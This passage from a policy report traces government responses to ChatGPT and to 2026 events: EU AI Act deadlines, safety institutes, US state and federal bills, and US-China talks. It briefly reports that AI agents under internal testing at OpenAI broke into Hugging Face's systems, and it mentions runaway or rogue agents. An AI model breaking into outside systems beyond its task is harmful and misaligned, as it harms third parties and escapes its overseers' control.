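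That last point is weaker than it looks, because a company seeking an advantage would support mild rules that it already meets and oppose strict ones that it does not. A sincere company would do the same if it thought the strict bill was badly written. Support for a rule that would burden the company itself, such as one letting outside inspectors delay its releases, would be better evidence of sincerity. OpenAI's suggestion that the UK's institute should have a central role in a new British regime might come close. But within weeks, reports appeared that OpenAI could withhold its next model from the same institute. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI objects to being tested when its rivals are not.

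A self-interested company can still propose a useful rule. The exemption from competition law is harder to judge, because an agreement among the leading developers to slow down could both reduce the danger and protect their profits. Exempting small companies would not help, because the agreement would be among large ones. But without some exemption from competition law, a company that wants to slow down may be unable to lawfully ask its rivals to do the same, and would have to choose between stopping alone and carrying on.

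## How governments responded to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four months later, on 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority became the first government body to act against it, ordering OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data. This was about half a year before any AI company published a frontier safety policy. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored the service four weeks later after adding an age check and telling users more about what it did with their data. The authority could act quickly because it was applying the EU's privacy law, which had been in effect since 2018, but that law didn't empower it to regulate whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

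China was the first to introduce new binding rules. Its regulators published a draft on generative AI in April 2023, and the final measures took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. They could move quickly partly because they had already written rules for recommendation algorithms and for AI-generated images and voices. Before launching an AI service that regulators think could shape public opinion, a company in China must register it, as Chee (2026) explains in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* Much of this system controls what chatbots tell people, so someone looking for rules on dangerous capabilities would date the first response later.

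ChatGPT was a smaller technical advance than its fame suggests. The model behind it closely resembled ones that OpenAI was already selling to programmers, and the main change that winter was that many more people had tried one. GPT-4, a larger advance, followed in March 2023, so most of the measures below were responses to both.

### One law, several clocks

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The draft regulated AI according to its use, with strict rules for purposes such as recruitment. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. The EU's national governments agreed on their position on the Act on 6 December 2022, six days after the release, and put off the details of any rules for general-purpose AI.

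The European Parliament added duties for models like the one behind ChatGPT to its version of the AI Act in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European developers. Negotiators settled the question in December after three days of talks. Developers must document their general-purpose models, and those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The law presumes a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) examines this threshold.

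The table follows the rules for general-purpose models. The dates up to entry into force come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

| Step | Date | Months from the Act's proposal | Months from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political agreement | December 2023 | 32 | 12 |
| Final approval by governments | May 2024 | 37 | 18 |
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 39 | 20 |
| Duties apply to new models | August 2025 | 51 | 32 |
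| Commission can fine developers | August 2026 | 63 | 44 |
| Duties apply to models released before August 2025 | August 2027 | 75 | 56 |

The EU took either one year or nearly five to respond to ChatGPT, depending on the end point. The right starting point also differs between parts of the AI Act. ChatGPT's release is a reasonable one for the chapter on general-purpose models, but the rules on recruitment software would probably exist without ChatGPT. It may even have delayed those rules, since negotiators had to agree on an extra chapter.

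The existing bill saved a lot of time. If the Commission had proposed a new law on the day of ChatGPT's release and the process had again taken 39 months, the law would have entered into force in March 2026 instead of August 2024. Kingdon's theory would predict this for a government that already had a draft. But Canada is a counterexample. Its government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, and the bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

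The technology kept changing in the meantime. The EU AI Act's duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5. Caputo argues that the Act's training-compute threshold suits models that improve through ever larger training runs better than models that improve by reasoning for longer during use. The Commission can update the threshold without a new law, so this part of the Act could adapt faster than the rest.

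### The amendment of 2026

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). One reason was that the technical standards companies would need for compliance were late. The amendment delayed the rules by 12 to 16 months and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them were due to apply (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

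The EU took just over eight months to delay its AI rules, about a fifth of the time it had taken to make them. The delay was quicker partly because a new date is easier to draft than a new law and everyone involved faced the same deadline.

The National Law Review cautions companies against reading the amendment as a broad pause. The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in place and banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. It therefore enacted a simple, popular ban while postponing the complicated rules, much as Boushey's data on American states would suggest.

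### Institutes without powers

In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models. That November, at a summit it hosted at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the first AI safety institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts the British, American and Japanese institutes as the first wave. None of the three had regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues think the safety institute may be the first kind of AI institution that several governments set up in a similar form.

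| Jurisdiction | Launch or announcement | Months from ChatGPT | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | 11 | New name in February 2025 |
| United States | November 2023 | 11 | New names in June 2025 and October 2026 |
| European Union (AI Office) | Early 2024 | About 15 | Power to fine developers from August 2026 |
| Japan | February 2024 | 15 | – |
| Singapore | May 2024 | 18 | – |
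| Canada | November 2024 | 23 | – |
| South Korea | November 2024 | 24 | – |
| France | January 2025 | 26 | – |
| India | January 2025 | 26 | – |
| Australia | November 2025 | 36 | – |

The summits appear to have influenced when governments founded their institutes, as they did the timing of many companies' safety policies. Seven of the ten institutes appeared within three weeks of a summit or of the launch of their international network. *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (The Korea Times, 2024), for instance, describes South Korea's institute as a follow-up to the May 2024 summit in Seoul. Leaders in Seoul had agreed to cooperate on AI safety science, and exactly six months later ten members launched the network in San Francisco. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned joint tests and shared ways of interpreting the results.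 Summits give governments a deadline for emulating one another, because hosts want something to announce and guests want something to bring.

Half of the network's ten founding members had an institute by May 2024, a half-adoption time of 18 months after ChatGPT's release. But governments joined the network because they had or planned an institute. The 28 countries and the EU that attended the Bletchley summit are a fairer population, since most had no such plans at the time. Ten of these 29 (34%) had launched or announced an institute by the end of 2025. Five more are EU countries without their own institute. If the EU's AI Office counts for them too, the total reached 15 of 29, just over half, when Australia announced its institute in November 2025, 36 months after ChatGPT's release.

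### New names and new mandates

The summits' emphasis on safety did not last. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Three days after the summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but also quoted the responsible minister saying that its work would not change. Both statements could be true if the institute had never focused on bias, and critics had already accused the first institutes of neglecting it.

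The United States went further in June 2025, when it turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said the centre would still test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. That could include rules produced by the international safety effort the institute began as part of.

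The centre still kept testing and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026), but its influence is less clear. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed a new director after four days in April 2026 and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. By November the centre had been renamed again, still had no permanent leader, and its staff were informally reporting to the White House (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Some people hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more money, while critics feared for its independence.

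The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has always had a budget of $10 million a year. A bill in Congress would establish it in law and give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor thinks it needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it. Its members have since met in Seoul and published a best-practice document, which suggests they still find it useful to compare methods.

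### An American order and a failed ban

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's later threshold, and to share the results of their safety tests. Because Congress had no part in it, the order was quick to issue and easy to withdraw. President Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Caputo notes that many of the rules it had called for stayed in place until agencies could rescind them.

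Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and an attempt to attach a similar one to a defence bill failed that December. Trump responded with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but governors may not want to risk losing the money.

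### Colorado, California and New York

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in May 2024, almost 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, a concern much older than chatbots. Legislators later delayed the law's effective date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. The AI company xAI challenged the law in court, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

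Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, so the original law never took effect in its two years on the statute book (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new version requires companies to tell people about automated decisions but drops the duty to assess a system's impact (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It is due to take effect in January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time.

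Goodwin links Colorado's retreat to Trump's order and to the EU's decision to delay its own rules. Repeal may well spread between governments, as adoption does, but the EU's example can at most have made it easier for Colorado to finish revising its law. The state's legislators had been trying to do so since 2024, and EU negotiators agreed to the delay only a week before Polis signed.

California adopted a milder AI safety law after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors, and would have exposed developers to lawsuits if a model caused a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost even when their uses were harmless. He asked a group of experts for advice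 and, exactly a year after the veto, signed SB 53. This law requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require developers to hire auditors or to be able to shut down their models.

SB 53 became law in California 34 months after ChatGPT's release and took effect in January 2026. It shows that a failed bill can speed up a later one. After the veto of SB 1047, the new bill already had a sponsor, a debate to build on and a list of objections to answer.

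New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, also aimed at developers of the most advanced models, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours against California's 15 days. Its law applies from January 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT's release.

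### Did other countries copy the EU?

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies apply EU rules worldwide and other governments then adopt similar laws. The EU's privacy law is the usual example, and many people expected the AI Act to be the next one.

Among the large economies, South Korea has the AI law closest to the EU's. Its National Assembly passed an AI Basic Act in December 2024, less than five months after the EU's law entered into force. The Korean act puts special duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, a category similar to the EU's "high-risk" uses. A month before the vote, the head of Korea's safety institute said he hoped the act would pass and be compatible with the EU's, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

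In other ways the Korean act differs from the EU's. It bans nothing, and its largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, while the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act's threshold for the most powerful models is 10²⁶ operations, the same as in Biden's order rather than the EU act, and California's SB 53 also uses that number. So on this point Biden's order has influenced later laws more than the EU's permanent law has, even though it lasted less than 15 months.

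Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes research and use. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government, but the law contains no penalties. Britain promised a law on advanced AI but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not approved it a year later.

The clearest copies of the EU's AI Act are more recent and come from smaller economies. Kazakhstan's law of November 2025 bans AI that manipulates people or gives them social scores, as the EU does. In December 2025, Vietnam passed a law that sorts AI systems by risk and sets the strictest requirements for the riskiest.

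All of these countries acted before the EU's high-risk rules had applied to anyone, so they cannot have learned from the rules' results. They may have wanted access to the European market, admired the EU's approach, or needed a text to start from. Officials could also have come up with sorting AI by risk independently, since it is an obvious idea. Das and Guha made the same point about the categories in AI registers.

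By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Because the same model is used worldwide, a developer's assessment of its dangers for the EU also applies elsewhere. But a company can turn off a chatbot's features in one region much more easily than a carmaker can build a separate car for it. Meta refused to sign the code, and in 2024 it had said it would keep one of its models out of the EU because of regulatory uncertainty.

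There is some evidence of a Brussels effect, but the effect is weaker than many people expected. Other governments have borrowed the EU's categories more readily than its penalties, and the effect on companies is strongest for the few rules about models themselves. The evidence for a Brussels effect could become stronger once the high-risk rules apply and other governments can see whether they work, but it could also become weaker, since the EU has shown that it is willing to postpone those rules.

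### What came quickly and what lasted

The speed of these responses depended largely on how many people had to agree. Italy's regulator, which needed nobody's permission, acted four months after ChatGPT's release. Britain's ministers needed a budget for their taskforce and took five months, while the American order and the first institutes took eleven. Western laws that needed a legislative vote were enacted 18 to 37 months after the release, and even the fastest, in Colorado and the EU, built on older debates.

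If one leader created a measure alone, a later leader can usually end it without anyone else's approval, as happened to Biden's order. Most of the institutes also began with a decision by ministers, yet all ten still exist in some form. They may have survived because they cost little to run, impose no binding rules on companies and can take on whatever purpose a new government prefers.

Among binding rules, the time allowed before they took effect seems to have mattered.

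| Rules | Became law | Original start date | Gap in months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | July 2023 | August 2023 | 1 | Began on time |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 | Began on time |
| EU prohibitions | August 2024 | February 2025 | 6 | Began on time |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 | Began on time |
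| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | Began on time, with fines suspended |
| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | February 2026 | 20 | Postponed, then replaced |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 | Postponed by 16 months |
| EU duties for AI in products | August 2024 | August 2027 | 36 | Postponed by 12 months |

All five sets of rules with a gap of a year or less began on time, and all three with a longer gap were late or never began. A long gap gives companies time to prepare, but also gives opponents time to lobby, sue and wait for an election. The gap may not be the cause, though. The three delayed sets of rules would have applied to thousands of businesses that make or use AI, whereas California's law and the EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to a small number of developers, many of which already had safety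 policies. Legislators probably allowed more time for the rules they expected to be hardest to follow.

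## How governments responded to the capability jumps and incidents of 2026

A capability jump and a security incident in 2026 gave governments new reasons to act on AI. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws at a pace that alarmed national security officials. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. By early December the US government had responded to both mainly with voluntary agreements, investigations and new task forces, and Congress had passed no law on AI safety.

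### Testing agreements after Mythos

Before Mythos, the Trump administration had opposed even fairly mild rules. On 12 February the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to loosen its safeguards for military use.

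The administration's position changed within weeks of the Mythos announcement. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that the White House considered requiring developers to submit their most advanced models for testing before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared this to FDA drug approval. On 5 May, less than five weeks after the Mythos announcement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from the Biden years.

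President Trump's executive order followed in June, about two months after Mythos, but Mondaq describes the testing it led to as voluntary. President Biden's order had taken longer, coming eleven months after ChatGPT, but it required developers to share their test results.

"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on developers, though. In June the government also suspended foreign citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models for several weeks, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

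### Twenty weeks after the breach

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. The table measures lags from Hugging Face's disclosure, except for the two responses to Mythos.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Trigger | Lag | Legal force | Begun before the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Testing agreements with three more developers | Mythos | Up to 34 days | Voluntary | Partly |
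| June | US executive order | Mythos | About 2 months | Voluntary testing | Unclear |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced in the House | Breach | 7 days | None yet | Probably |
| 20 August | Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | Breach | 35 days | Binding | Uses existing law |
| 9 September | California's auditing laws | Breach | 55 days | Binding | Probably |
| 20 September | US and China agree to set up an incident channel | Breach | 66 days | Political promise | Unclear |
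| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Breach | 75 days | Voluntary | Unclear |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force announced | Breach | 80 days | Task force | Unclear |
| 13 October | Justice Department task force | Breach | 89 days | Task force | Partly |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi agree on human control of military AI | Breach | 126 days | Unwritten | Unclear |
| 3 December | Deadlines for the White House accord | Breach | 140 days | Voluntary | Follows from the accord |

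State attorneys general could act early because they used existing laws, as Italy's privacy regulator had done with ChatGPT. Fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, asking it to preserve its records and saying it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August and California's issued one on 30 September, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*.

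California's auditing laws are the only new binding AI safety rules in the table, and the breach may have had little to do with them. The state's legislature normally stops taking new bills in February and ends its session in August, so legislators were probably working on these laws well before July. The breach may still have won the laws votes or led to stricter wording. Illinois's audit law predates the breach, so it can't be a response to it, even though it looks like one.

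If California's laws would also have passed without the breach, then the breach had led to no new binding AI safety law in the United States after 20 weeks. But most state legislatures finish their sessions by early summer, so the states' inaction in the autumn of 2026 is weak evidence that they didn't want to act. When ChoicePoint made its disclosure, by contrast, nearly all of the legislatures were in session.

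In the White House accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and form independent board committees. President Trump called the accord morally binding. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord took 75 days to sign, and it will take 168 days for all six companies to have an auditor if they keep to the schedule.

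The new task forces are only partly about safety. Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, which takes its name from the administration's preferred term for AI. The force told developers to report incidents and began work in October with a 120-day deadline, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Trump also told it to keep America ahead in AI, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) notes.

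The Justice Department's task force will coordinate prosecutions and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It also takes over the work of an AI task force the department announced in January, before either trigger (Bracewell's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). A count of new institutions would include the task force as a response to the breach, although part of its work began earlier.

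What followed is also hard to attribute to the breach alone. Before companies signed the accord, other developers disclosed similar incidents, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, and Dario Amodei called for slower development. When a second event occurs while governments are still responding to the first, the lag between each event and its response is uncertain.

### Reporting rules that might miss the next breach

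Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It would also let the department order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

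Yet the bill might not have covered the breach. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast notes in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). This mismatch suggests that the sponsors had written much of the bill before the breach, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

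Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that European law required OpenAI to report the breach, and the company informed the EU's AI Office. But he warns that the same law may not cover future incidents. Rules written for products on sale are likely to have such gaps, because developers work with their most capable models for months before selling them, and a dangerous model may do harm during that time.

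Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five leading developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The request is not binding, but its deadline is much shorter than the 15 days California allows. Faster reporting could also produce more reports than anyone can read. Dempsey cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents at leading developers. If companies reported 20,000 a year, officials would receive about 55 a day, so how a rule defines an incident may matter more than how soon a company has to report it.

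### Why Congress had not acted

The breach became public 110 days before the 3 November midterm elections. By mid-September, Congress had almost no chance left of passing an AI law before the vote, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026). Senator John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. He thought no AI bill could otherwise pass before the election, and probably not in the session after it either. Senate opponents blocked a bill to create an AI safety board.

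Lawmakers had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026), but none had become the obvious choice. Kingdon listed this as one reason policy windows close.

One of the main disputes was over state laws. A draft by Senate negotiators would have required AI companies to take reasonable care and allowed the government to block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had already signed a letter against a House draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. Some supporters of regulation had reason to prefer no federal law to one that protected people less than the state laws it replaced.

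Congress had also failed to act after ChatGPT. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised nine closed meetings on AI for senators. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data later failed despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the secrecy, because neither the press nor the public learned why a law might be needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. In 2026 senators held a public hearing on rogue AI agents, but there was still no law by December, so openness alone was not enough in the short term.

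Even a popular bill could have fallen short of the 60 votes, out of 100, that most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump could have vetoed one that passed. His administration has opposed binding safety mandates, so lawmakers had little reason to spend scarce time before an election on a bill he might reject.

### The midterms and the bills they left behind

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and from January 2027 will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They will still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted and all Democrats agreed, they would need another 31 votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

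Democrats disagree among themselves over licensing, liability and taxes on AI companies, according to the National Law Review, which expects hearings to come before laws. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI committee because it would take power from their own committees. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus to help write bills and advise Congress after incidents.

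The proposals range from shutdown orders to a ban.

| Proposal | Form by 4 December 2026 | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to block releases |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Approval required before each advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill under revision | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders |
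| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill in committee | Shutdown orders from the Department of Homeland Security |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bills in both chambers | A pause on advanced development until a new agency exists |
| National AI Charter Act | Outline only | A federal charter as a condition of doing business |
| Anthropic's proposal | Private draft | Outside reviews, and court orders to halt dangerous models |

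The FRONTIER Act was probably introduced on or after 23 July. The House numbers its bills in order, and the act's number, H.R. 9925, is higher than that of the Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which appeared that day. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities and Prospects for AI Legislation in the New Congress* (2026) says that the FRONTIER Act's sponsor introduced it in June, but that is more likely the date of the draft it was based on. By either date, work on the act began before the breach.

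None of these proposals had become law by 4 December. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three most serious bills, which also include MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act. SAFE would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and how much of its research the company hands over to AI. But most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, so if the president signed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, two years after the breach. Three sets of AI rules in the previous section also allowed more than a year before taking effect, and governments had already postponed or replaced all three.

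The House draft of June and the Senate draft of September would both have overridden state laws. None of the three newer bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The election is a plausible reason, but the difference also reflects who wrote the bills, since Democrats lead all three.

Congress was closer to acting on chip exports, because of a spy scandal rather than the breach. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US officials believed a former executive of a major Nvidia customer, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions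 to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The scandal led to more action in weeks than the breach had in months because export controls already had a legal basis, several drafts and support from both parties. Counting all "AI laws" after July as responses to the breach would wrongly include these measures.

### Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union already had a law it could use to respond to the breach, and by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had said she would invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down, and had promised to work with countries such as Canada and Britain on testing models.

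The EU's main change to its AI law in 2026, by contrast, was to delay the rules for high-risk uses. Negotiators agreed to the delay on 7 May, two days after the new American testing agreements. The talks had nearly collapsed a week earlier, when Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, pressed for regulated products to be exempt from the act. Mythos can't explain the delay, because the Commission had proposed it the previous November.

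Britain had not introduced an AI bill. In mid-September, two months after the breach, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused". It recommended a new AI law, an independent oversight body and a legal basis for the AI Security Institute, which still needs developers' consent to test their models. The government had hinted at an AI bill for some time but had not yet published a consultation, the usual first step. Australia had announced its own institute in November 2025, so neither event of 2026 prompted it.

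### Talks between the United States and China

Finnemore and Sikkink would call the United States and China critical states for rules on the most advanced models. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round of a new dialogue on AI between the two governments. The governments agreed to keep talking and to set up an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent named runaway agents among the risks he wanted to discuss, so the talks were probably linked to the Hugging Face breach (信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

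Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the alert system at the White House later that month. In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He made no commitment to limit the technology itself.

Trump and Xi last met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" were a good thing, but when a reporter asked what that meant, he said he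 and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

The United States and China confirmed 27 November as the date for the next round of their AI dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The agreement on an alert line came 66 days after the breach, which is fast by diplomatic standards. The convention on early warning took five months after Chernobyl, but it was a legal text that specified when a country had to warn others. Ten days before the planned November round of talks, neither the U.S. nor China had said publicly who would staff the AI line or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Until they do, the agreement is closer to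 the IAEA's voluntary guidelines of 1985, which did prove useful when disaster came, than to the convention that replaced them.

### What voters told pollsters

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This isn't clear evidence of a mandate for AI safety, because the question combined the two subjects, and voters worried about their power bills would have given the same answer as voters worried about human extinction. Data centres can raise electricity bills and use a lot of water, and voters in the same election passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them.

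The question also let voters call AI a major factor even if they cared more about many other issues. The pollster David Shor ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters before the election, and AI came 22nd, about level with crime. That ranking is probably the better guide for a legislator deciding what to spend time on. Shor also found that AI had gained as much importance in a single week as in the whole previous year.

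More people support action on AI than pay attention to the issue. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. Shor found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action, even after pollsters had reminded people of the risk from China. He also found that 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". This does not mean that 64% expect a catastrophe, since a person who thinks the chance is small might still say that AI could pose a threat.

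The blogger thezvi, who reports Shor's figures, believes a "preference cascade" is under way. In his account, concern about AI grew after the breach and reached a tipping point when the Anthropic researcher resigned. Others then spoke up, including an engineer who left Google because he thought AI was progressing too fast. Members of Congress who had been hard to reach began asking safety advocates for advice. One meeting was planned with a single representative, but about six came.

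The term fits Kuran's theory only if people already held these views and were hiding them. This is plausible for AI company employees, since Thezvi writes that current staff are discouraged from discussing extinction risk and that those who speak publicly have mostly left. But the lawmakers seem to have been learning something new. They asked basic questions, such as how much time was left, and the advocate who met them thought they were asking for the first time. Only private surveys from before July could settle whether people already held these views.

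The change might last longer if people have stopped hiding a view than if they are reacting to a frightening story, since interest in the story may fade when the news moves on. Thezvi doubts that public hostility to AI would fully survive if more voters came to treat AI as a major issue.

### The case against new rules

Some opponents of new rules say existing law is enough. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, thinks current cyber laws are likely sufficient, according to Bolt's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face's CEO Says We Doesn't Need* (2026). His view carries some weight because his company was the victim of the attack. Within three weeks, the attorneys general also found existing laws to investigate under. But laws against hacking usually require intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent breaks in without being told to. Two bills in Congress would close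 that gap by making developers or operators liable, without giving anyone power over model releases.

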